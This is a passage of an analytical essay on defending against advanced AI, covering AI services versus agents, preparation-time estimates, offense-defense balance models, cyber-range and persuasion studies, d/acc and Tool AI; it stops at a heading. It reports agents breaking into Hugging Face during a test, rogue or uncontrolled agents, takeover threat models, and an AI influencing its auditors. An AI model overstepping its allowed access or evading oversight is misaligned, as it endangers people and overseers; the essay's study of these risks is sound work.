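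Anthropic's definition of an agent, as quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 1*, gives some support to both sides. An agent begins with a command from a user or a discussion with one. Once the task is clear, it plans and operates independently and may return to the user for information or judgment. The command makes the agent resemble a service, and the independent planning is what Branwen predicted. Whether it counts as an AI service depends on whether the limits on its task, resources and time hold, and they don't always. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July while working on an assigned test.

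### The record up to October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025), and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimates that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates show slower growth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time.

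A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI runs, so a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two working days. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and have clear criteria for success, so they reveal little about whether a model would pursue an aim of its own.

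These horizons weaken the reason Shah gave in 2019 for a delay, which was that it was unclear how to train a system to plan over a long time. A horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, is not the very long term he meant, but horizons are growing quickly. If they doubled every four months, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years. That extrapolates far beyond anything METR has tested, and progress could slow well before then.

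The laboratories' figures about their own research show a similar trend. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent.

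In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

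Drexler correctly predicted that people would automate AI research one piece at a time and that laboratories would use the resulting systems in their own work. But he expected specialized systems to do the pieces, and general models now do many of them, working for hours as agents. A laboratory that has the services therefore already has many of the parts of a unified agent. No superintelligent agent exists, so we don't yet know whether superintelligent services or agents will come first, but there has been little reason so far to expect a long gap between them.

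### A worked estimate

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the gap matters. In the worst case, the preparation period lasts only until the next comparable developer catches up with the leader, because Dai's objection implies that somebody will then build a dangerous agent at once. The time left over is therefore:

time left = lead over the next comparable developer − design time − rollout time

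A positive result means that defenders finish early. A negative one means that a comparable agent could exist before the defense is complete.

The time lag between the leading models and the best open-weight models gives a rough measure of how much time there is to prepare. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards and run it as an agent. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months overall. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

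Nobody has measured the other two quantities for a worldwide defense, so this example assumes three months for design and twelve for rollout. Twelve months is optimistic, judging by how slowly businesses have adopted much simpler AI. They hesitated to hand much work to AI models in 2025, according to Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026). Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, told Axios that more capable models don't instantly automate a task, because people still have to build a lot of supporting software. He called office work ten times messier than programming, and protecting hospitals, power grids and laboratories may well be messier still.

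The result is 4 − 3 − 12 = −11 months with the shortest lag and 7 − 3 − 12 = −8 months with the longest, so a comparable agent could appear eight to eleven months before the defense was finished. The table adds three cases in which defenders do better.

| Case | Lead (months) | Design | Rollout | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest measured lag | 4 | 3 | 12 | −11 |
| Longest measured lag, cyber tasks | 7 | 3 | 12 | −8 |
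| Same lag, designs ready beforehand | 7 | 0 | 12 | −5 |
| Same lag, designs ready and half the rollout done beforehand | 7 | 0 | 6 | +1 |
| A lead of 18 months, nothing done beforehand | 18 | 3 | 12 | +3 |

The estimate may be too pessimistic. Even after a comparable model exists, someone has to build an agent from it and then misuse it or lose control of it before it becomes a threat. Developers of open models may also fall behind as training becomes more expensive, or stop publishing their best work. The same lead also gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If time horizons double every four months, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival can, so defenders would have considerably better tools while the lead lasted.

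The estimate may also be too optimistic. Rivals that keep their models private may be closer behind the leader than the open models are, and a thief who copied the leader's model would eliminate the lead. The leader might also lose control of one of its own agents. Dai also worried that harmful services might arrive first, since many services that reduce risk need broad judgment, for example about how a new technology will disrupt society, while many that increase risk only need to solve technical problems. If that happens, attackers will be active before defenders can start preparing.

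### What could make the result positive

A longer lead would be the most direct way to gain time to prepare. Automated AI research could widen the lead, as Drexler grants, and governments might also deliberately slow development. The constraints he mentions in section 29.4 suggest a narrower measure, which is that providers of the strongest services could refuse to build unbounded agents. That would help only until an equally strong service without the restriction became available, so on present figures the lag of open-weight models would also limit the time gained.

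Defenders can do the design work early. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that a late turn toward defense is feasible without agreement today. Analysts and planners can study verification and plan transitions while their governments continue to compete, so that leaders have options ready when circumstances force a change. Early design work saves at most three months in the example. The designs would also be incomplete, because nobody can run a contest between superintelligent red teams and blue teams until superintelligent AI exists.

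Rollout takes the longest, so shortening it would help most. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that people's capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems will grow enormously, which would allow a rapid, coordinated deployment of defenses. If a year-long rollout took two months instead, defenders with a seven-month lead could spend three months on design and still finish with two months to spare. But attackers would have the same capacity, and not every step would speed up equally. AI can write a software patch in minutes, but measured repair times show that organizations take far longer to install one. Laws, budgets and agreements between states also depend on how quickly people can negotiate and approve them.

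Defenders could instead begin the rollout with the AI they already have, before superintelligent-level services exist. They would not have a clean head start, because weaker agents would be active during the work and some would attack it. But they would also not need to finish everything before the first agent of that level appears. They would have to improve their protection in each field at least as fast as the agents improved, and in some fields an attacker needs to succeed only once.

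## Testing whether defense can hold against attack

An attacker who needs only one success is most dangerous when attempts are cheap, so whether defense can hold depends heavily on the offense-defense balance. Scholars of international security first used this term for the conquest of territory. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

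### How growing investment changes the balance

A single ratio can mislead because it may change when both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a border wall. Half a wall protects very little because attackers go around it, so doubling the spending to finish it provides far more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the war might have gone notably better for the defense if both sides had had twice the resources.

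They therefore describe the balance with a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. An analyst can use it to ask how much an attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success against a given defense, or how well the attacker would do if the defender always invested, say, three times as much.

Their cyber example concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a system contains N flaws, the attacker has the capacity to find A of them, and the defenders can find D. If each side's finds are a random sample, the attacker's expected number of zero days is

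min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

This is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defenders missed. The table shows the result for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker can find | Zero days if defenders can find as many | Zero days if defenders can find three times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 30 | 21 | 3 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

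When both sides have equal capacity, better tools help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels the two sides mostly find different flaws, but at high levels the defenders miss very few. Defenders with triple the attacker's capacity never face more than about eight zero days, and they reach safety much sooner. This supports giving defenders a very large advantage in resources, as Drexler wants.

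The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time. It also counts a flaw as closed once the defenders find it, although somebody still has to repair it. Another simplification favors the attacker, because the model ignores that two sides using similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer zero days.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the same pattern appears wherever a fully covered weak point is safe, defenders can eventually cover every weak point, and an attack must get through at least one to succeed. The second condition is the most likely to fail.

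Reducing a strong offensive advantage to a moderate one could make the world worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but shorter and less destructive. However, a rogue agent may not respond to deterrence as these model states do.

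### Many weak points and several layers

Defenders must close every gap, and an attacker needs only one. The online essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* refers to this as the "many-to-one" problem. Suppose there are n weak points and defenders leave each one open with probability p, independently of the others. All of them are closed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is open is

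1 − (1 − p)^n

If defenders must secure 10,000 weak points and have a 0.01% chance of leaving each one open, they have a 63% chance of leaving at least one open. To reduce that to 1%, they would have to make no more than one mistake per million points.

A hole in the defenses may not lead to disaster, because an attacker has to find it and may then meet further barriers. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, the chance of getting past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Several modest barriers can therefore make a strong defense. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts without being noticed has a 55% chance of getting through at least once, so defenders also need to notice failed attacks and respond to them.

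Both calculations assume independence, which is easy to lose. If three layers run on the same AI model or come from the same supplier, one flaw can open all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding such a flaw, and each layer still fails 20% of the time overall. The chance of passing all three layers then rises from 0.8% to about 5.4%, nearly all of it due to the shared flaw. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. Shared software has a more mixed effect on the many-to-one problem. Running identical software on 10,000 machines makes it less likely that any of them has a hole, but any hole that does exist is present in all of them.

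Drexler expects that developers will be able to build diverse AI systems of similar ability and have them check one another, which would restore some independence. It is uncertain how much, because systems from different companies may have learned from much the same data and share blind spots.

### What Drexler's design competition can show

Drexler's contest between red teams and blue teams would provide estimates of such numbers before a real attack. For example, a red team might propose a swarm of tiny armed drones. The organizers could assume that the drones never break down and always find their targets, but give the blue team a thousand interceptors for each drone. If the blue team still loses, its design is inadequate. If it wins easily, the organizers can reduce its advantage until it starts to lose, to learn how large a margin the real defense needs.

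The simulation favors the attacker by idealizing the attack, so a defense that holds in it should also hold against the real attack, which will have breakdowns and bad luck. The simulation must still be right about physics and the defenders' own equipment, because mistakes there could favor either side.

The bias cannot help against an attack that nobody thought of. Drexler therefore asks for a nearly complete survey of possible technology, but no team could confirm that it had finished one. If the red teams stop finding new kinds of attack, they may have found them all or run out of ideas.

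Organizers could use a method that ecologists use to count animals to estimate how many kinds of attack the red teams have missed, although Drexler doesn't propose this. Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of attack, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. If the teams searched independently, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. They have found 70 kinds between them, so about 30 remain. Teams that use the same AI model will produce similar lists, so the method will underestimate how many kinds remain.

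Drexler gives a better answer in the later steps of his proposal, which are to monitor untrustworthy actors' physical capabilities and limit them where necessary. An actor with little energy, material and equipment can't carry out most large attacks, including unforeseen ones. These limits protect less well against attacks that need few physical resources, such as pathogens, malicious software or manipulation through conversation.

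The competition would also create a danger, because it would produce a catalog of the most effective weapons anyone could design. The defenders would have to keep that catalog secret from the people and agents they were defending against.

### Byrnes's argument that defense will fail

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that defense would fail even if the defenders had an equally capable or better AI. In his example, DeepMind builds a helpful AGI that takes only politically acceptable actions. The following year, Meta loses control of a similarly capable AGI that wants to kill everyone. Byrnes thought that DeepMind's AGI could protect the world only through drastic acts that DeepMind would not permit, such as preventing Meta's from being built.

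He also expected many groups to have enough computing power for a dangerous AGI within years of the first one. Defenders could offer other developers a safe design, but the chance that at least one refuses it approaches 100% as the number of developers grows, which is another case of the many-to-one problem.

Much of Byrnes's argument is that a defending AI would need permission to act, while a rogue agent would not. To protect military drones or the power grid from an AI attacker, the defender would need deep access to computers that belong to armies and electricity companies, which might take years to trust it. To counter a mass disinformation campaign, it might have to run a campaign of its own. Byrnes also expected a careful company to refuse if its AI asked to improve itself, think up ways to destroy the world and then work out defenses. Drexler's competition requires much the same research,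 although bounded services would do it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI risk, replied that an aligned AGI with a head start could develop radically better technology and expand its industry in space. It could then build enough equipment to block attacks on people without entering any other country's territory. He pointed out that commercial asteroid mining is already politically acceptable. The plan would fail if physics allowed a weapon that no defense could stop, but he saw little reason in current science to expect one. Byrnes doubted that a cautious company would let its AI do anything so ambitious.

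Another participant questioned whether a country can protect itself only if every other country complies, since defensive AI could watch for pathogens and other weapons locally and legally. The participant also thought few kinds of attack could reliably kill even a tenth of humanity, because people would isolate themselves, armies would protect food supplies, and repeating the same kind of attack would bring diminishing returns. Byrnes answered that an AGI could combine attacks, for instance by releasing a pathogen, bombing the factories that make protective equipment and causing long blackouts.

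These replies weaken Byrnes's claim that nothing can work. He had some reservations about it himself, writing that he felt much less strongly that a pivotal act was necessary than that people needed to work out the right answer. His point about permission still stands, and Drexler's proposal addresses it only if there is a long preparation period in which defenders could win the trust of the institutions they want to protect. Seth Herd, who discusses the same problem in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the number of self-improving AGIs to grow if nobody stops their spread. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, he concluded that a benevolent takeover or preventing proliferation was probably the only strategy that would work in the long term.

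The balance also differs between fields, and an attacker can choose among them. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if nanotechnology turned out to be easy to defend against, building defenses would make at least as much sense as striking first, but a hostile superintelligence would attack in some other way. A strong average across fields is therefore not very reassuring if one important field is weak.

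### Cyberattacks

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model fits software best, because a program has a finite number of flaws and defenders can, in principle, find them all. Software is also the field with the most measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network where the attacker already has a foothold. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a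 previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates time horizons, at an 80% success rate, for shorter cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long they would take on the rest. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

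The tests are running out of hard tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It was limited to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, and AISI says this limit causes the results to understate what the models can do.

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no attack route planted by its designers. The models started with a connection to the network and no passwords, and had to obtain the encoded password of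 the research network's chief administrator account.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A successful attack on this network therefore cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra.

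The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This is a small example of the problem with layered defenses, since one mistake removed a barrier that should have worked independently.

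Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and advised organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days.

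All these tests measure what A buys against one fixed and largely passive D, but not how much a defender would have to spend to stop the same model. Measuring that would require running the attack repeatedly against networks with different levels of active defense, including AI defenders that find and repair flaws. AISI has said it plans to add active defenses to its ranges. Until it or someone else does so, the results establish that attack is getting cheaper, but not whether it is getting cheaper faster than defense.

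### Biological attacks

A pathogen can copy itself, so releasing it takes roughly the same resources whether it reaches few people or many. Defenders have to protect billions of bodies, which they can't update like software. Byrnes noted that researchers apparently created a working COVID-19 vaccine in a day, but that societies were too slow for this to help much. Better AI would therefore help little if it sped up only vaccine design, which was already fast, and not testing, manufacturing and delivery.

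The measurements again cover the attacker's abilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus from scratch as those using only the internet. AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. To make a weapon, an attacker with a feasible plan would still need materials, skill and a pathogen that spreads as intended.

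Of the four fields, biology currently gives the clearest reason to expect attackers to have the advantage, at least if they aim to cause a pandemic. Killing everyone would be much harder, because people can isolate themselves. Defenders could get closer to covering every weak point with barriers that work against any pathogen, such as clean indoor air, and could install them before anyone knows what the attack will be.

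### Physical attacks

Drexler concentrates on physical security, and theory gives him some support. Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion across a front with ten possible points of attack, where an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. One unit of force is the most that can usefully fit at a point. If each side has two units, the attacker can concentrate on two points and get 1.2 units through. If each side has five, the defender can place half a unit at every point, so the attacker can't exceed two to one anywhere and nothing gets through. Because space at each point is limited, increasing the size of both armies eventually favors the defender.

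Missiles work differently. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every missile, on average 9% of the missiles get through. An attack with 100 missiles then lands 9 hits, and one with 1,000 lands 90, even though the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors. To keep the number of hits constant as the attack grows, the defender has to fire more interceptors at each missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

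Drones may be more like the armies. They can hover around a target, coordinate, and deal with several attackers in turn, so a large enough defending swarm might cover every approach. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and they expect growing swarms to help attackers at first.

Defenders can also count the physical forces they face. Armies, missile forces and drone factories are large enough for monitoring to detect, so defenders can limit A as well as increase D. However, neither side in these models is superintelligent, and new weapons could change the numbers that are fixed in the models.

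### Persuasion

Persuasion is the attack on which AI has been compared most directly with human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000.

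The human debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters practiced with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, they narrowed the gap but did not close it. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. AI also had a larger effect on donations. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence, compared with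 an unrelated chat.

Most of the change in opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An attacker would therefore have to keep talking to people or get them to act immediately.

Like the cyber ranges, these experiments had no defender. Nobody argued the opposite case or checked the claims while people were reading them. A second AI might cancel much of the effect if people consulted it. Messaging platforms could also limit how fast AI accounts write, if they could recognize those accounts. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help on its own, because earlier research found that it did not make them less persuasive.

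An agent could get past defenses in the other fields without changing public opinion, by persuading one administrator to reset a password or one official to leave a system running. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that an AI with its own aims could influence the people who audit it. Their participants were paid volunteers discussing policy, so the results don't show how often trained staff with strict procedures would give in.

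## Choosing which technologies to develop first

Defenders can't strengthen every field at once, so they have to decide which technologies to speed up. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies, especially any that could threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against nature or other technologies. He calls this differential technology development. The idea matters most to people who expect that somebody will eventually invent nearly everything that can be invented. On that view, defenders can't prevent a dangerous technology forever, but they can influence what already exists when it arrives. For example, a vaccine against a whole family of viruses is far more useful five years before somebody engineers a new member of that family than five years after.

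Drexler invokes Bostrom's idea in section 32.5 of his report, on the early deployment of security services. He extends it from research to equipment, because defenses must be built before they can protect anyone. His contest between red teams and blue teams would identify the defenses worth building, but it can't be held until superintelligent AI exists. People who want to start earlier need a rule they can apply themselves.

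### Buterin's rule

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such a rule in November 2023 and called it d/acc, for defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology in general. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, without giving central authorities more power.

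He divides defense into four domains. In physical defense, he considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated technology, because broken supply chains would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defense includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people can make locally. He separates the two digital domains by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Stopping a thief from breaking into a digital wallet is cyber defense, while countering misinformation is "info defense", because people disagree much more about what counts as misinformation. One of his examples of info defense is Community Notes, a Twitter system that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

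In *d/acc* (2025), an update on the idea, Buterin proposes choosing technologies that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, so that they keep people safe even if the wrong people or AIs are in charge. An air filter easily meets this standard, but a military drone doesn't, because its effect depends on who commands it. Buterin had already objected in 2023 that enthusiasm for American military technology assumes America will reliably be on the right side.

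Buterin defends combining defense, decentralization and acceleration by considering what happens when people drop one of them. If they don't favor defense, attacks may stay easy, and somebody could offer protection and then remain in charge permanently. If they don't care about decentralization, the central authority can become the danger. If they give up acceleration, they lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. Michael Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, is more hopeful about restraint. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, he points out that people have given up dangerous technologies such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even though some of these technologies supported very profitable industries.

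### A shared ancestor and a disagreement about power

Neither of Buterin's two essays mentions Drexler or indicates that d/acc came from him. Buterin traces the idea to writing on differential technology development in the effective altruism movement, and links to a 2022 explanation by researchers at Oxford. Drexler cites Bostrom's book for the same concept, so the two proposals have a common origin. Otherwise, they come closest where Buterin mentions the Open Agency Architecture, which would split an AI's planning, execution and interpretation of the world into separate components, with people giving feedback in between. This looks a lot like a collection of services, but Buterin recommends it for keeping people involved in decisions and doesn't connect it with a worldwide defense.

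Drexler and Buterin differ most on who should provide the defense. Drexler would leave it to the well-resourced, impartial security services he proposes. Buterin distrusts such plans because too many of them give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope the group will use it wisely. He cites evidence from the Covid pandemic that includes the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne, and the possibility, still disputed, that government-funded research caused the outbreak.

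The two designs have opposite weaknesses. An impartial service would meet Buterin's objection, but Drexler doesn't explain how to keep one impartial. Tools spread among millions of owners are much harder for any one group to abuse, but some owners won't install them or will install them badly, and a rogue agent can look for those owners. Nobody would be responsible for closing the remaining gaps.

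In section 34 of his report, Drexler suggests something in between, although not specifically for security. Policymakers might divide complementary abilities among several organizations, so that each depends on the others and can see what they do. A security service built this way could be well equipped without letting any single owner turn it against everyone else. The organizations could still collude, or one of them could halt the whole service.

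Decentralization also takes continuing effort. Buterin reports that one program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the computers that secure Ethereum, and that its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. He therefore doubts that many competing superintelligent AIs would stay in balance on their own. Nielsen agrees, noting that markets for information often have one dominant winner. He adds that open-source software gives real control only to the tiny fraction of people who can modify it.

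In nine polls Buterin ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by a decade to letting a single group monopolize it, and the margin was at least two to one in seven of the polls. Nielsen points out that people who follow the co-founder of a decentralized currency system are likely to oppose central control, so the polls don't measure what the wider public thinks.

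### When there is little time

The criticism Buterin found most persuasive came from people who expect AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years later. If they are right, accelerating defense alone would be too slow, and governments would also have to hold back the dangerous work. In his 2025 update, Buterin responds with two measures.

He would first rely on legal liability. Users would be liable for harm they cause with AI, which would encourage tools that respond to the user's wishes. Companies that develop or provide AI would share the liability because they can afford to pay. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or data center would then have a financial reason to secure its computers before an attack. He admits that liability does little to restrain armies. It also deters less when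 the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for.

If that isn't enough, he would build the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one laboratory running while shutting down the rest. Consumer computers would be exempt.

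The earlier estimate left defenders eight to eleven months short of the preparation time they need. A one-year pause would instead give them one to four months to spare, but only if their own work continued at full speed. The all-or-nothing design would also stop the chips that run their AI services, so the pause would help most with work that needs little computing power, such as installing equipment, and defenders would want their designs ready beforehand. Buterin regards both measures as temporary because in about five years laptops will probably be able to do whatever supercomputers can do now.

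### Limiting AI to tools

Buterin wants developers to build AI as tools for now, instead of highly autonomous agents, and later to connect people and AI more closely, for instance through brain-computer interfaces. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants to make the limit to tools a policy. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he considers the autonomy, generality and very high capability of AI systems. He has few worries about a system with only one of these properties, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. He would prohibit systems that fully combine all three, partly by capping the computing power developers may use.

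Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and requires that people have meaningful control over them and make the key decisions. When a tool acts by itself, its makers should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical systems. For some properties, such as whether a person can always switch the system off, he hopes for mathematical proof. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he acknowledges that proving properties of complex AI is very ambitious.

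Aguirre's tools could also be parts of larger systems. Many components, some of them opaque, would work together under human supervision, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. This is close to Drexler's model, but Drexler expects services far beyond human ability in every field, whereas Aguirre thinks tools are probably manageable only while they remain comparable to today's leading systems. Under Aguirre's limits, defenders would have weaker tools than Drexler assumes, and so would attackers if governments enforced the limits everywhere. Aguirre accepts that this would delay cures for diseases. He argues that waiting is still better, because people can build AGI once it is safe but can't undo a catastrophe.

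For national security, he proposes that the United States replace any race to AGI with an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems. The project would build security mechanisms into AI chips, improve methods of formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification), rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, and apply AI to science.

Aguirre and Buterin disagree about openness. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can remove the models' safeguards, and would spread the benefits through public ownership and AI assistants that are legally bound to serve their users. In a later essay, Buterin proposes requiring companies to share more of their technology, as reported in Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*. Openness is much easier to defend for an air tester, which is of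 little use to an attacker, than for an AI model that can plan an attack.

### Sorting a candidate technology

Buterin's test asks whether a technology naturally favors protection, but it gives little help with cases in which the answer depends on timing or on who uses it. Four questions make it more practical:

1. Who gains from it, and does that change if an attacker has it too?
2. How quickly can an attacker copy it?
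3. What does it reveal, and to whom?
4. Does it work when only some people adopt it?

A technology that does well on all four criteria is worth speeding up and sharing openly. One that fails the second may still be worth developing if defenders can finish using it before attackers catch up. Defenders should not develop a technology that helps attackers more than defenders even when defenders have it first.

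AI that finds flaws in software is a difficult case because attackers and defenders can both use it. Open-weight models lag leading models by four to seven months, which suggests that attackers will soon have similar tools. The AI also produces a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Partial adoption helps those who repair their systems, but publishing a repair can show attackers which flaw to exploit in systems that haven't installed it.

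Whether a flaw-finding tool helps defenders more than attackers depends on how fast defenders can make repairs. Suppose defenders use the tool to find 80 serious flaws and repair ten a month. If attackers get the tool after four months, 40 flaws are still open, and if they get it after seven months, ten are. If defenders can repair 20 a month, they finish within four months, so in this example doubling the speed of repair does more than extending the lead from four months to seven. Funders should therefore support automated repair first, or at least together with flaw-finding, and restrict the flaw-finding tool to defenders while repairs are under way.

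Pathogen detection is a much better candidate, because nearly everyone gains from an early warning and copying a detector doesn't help anybody make a virus. However, an attacker could test a pathogen against the device and modify it until the device misses it, so detectors that read all the genetic material in a sample are preferable to tests for known threats. Monitoring wastewater reveals little about individuals, but personal air testers could reveal where people have been, so Buterin would protect the testers' data with cryptography.

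Detection also works with partial adoption, although the amount needed depends on what else is in place. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and that air filtering reduces this to 1.8. Suppose also that people who wear masks when a detector warns them, and stay home when they test positive, infect 80% fewer others. If a is the share of people who do this, the outbreak shrinks when

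1.8 × (1 − 0.8a) < 1

This requires the share a to be above about 56%. Without filtering, the starting number is 3 and a must be above about 83%. These figures are invented, but they show how equipment that works without anyone's cooperation reduces how much the other defenses depend on cooperation. Buterin describes a similar combination in an imagined pandemic of 2042, which ends because 60% of people follow the advice.

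### Paying for defense

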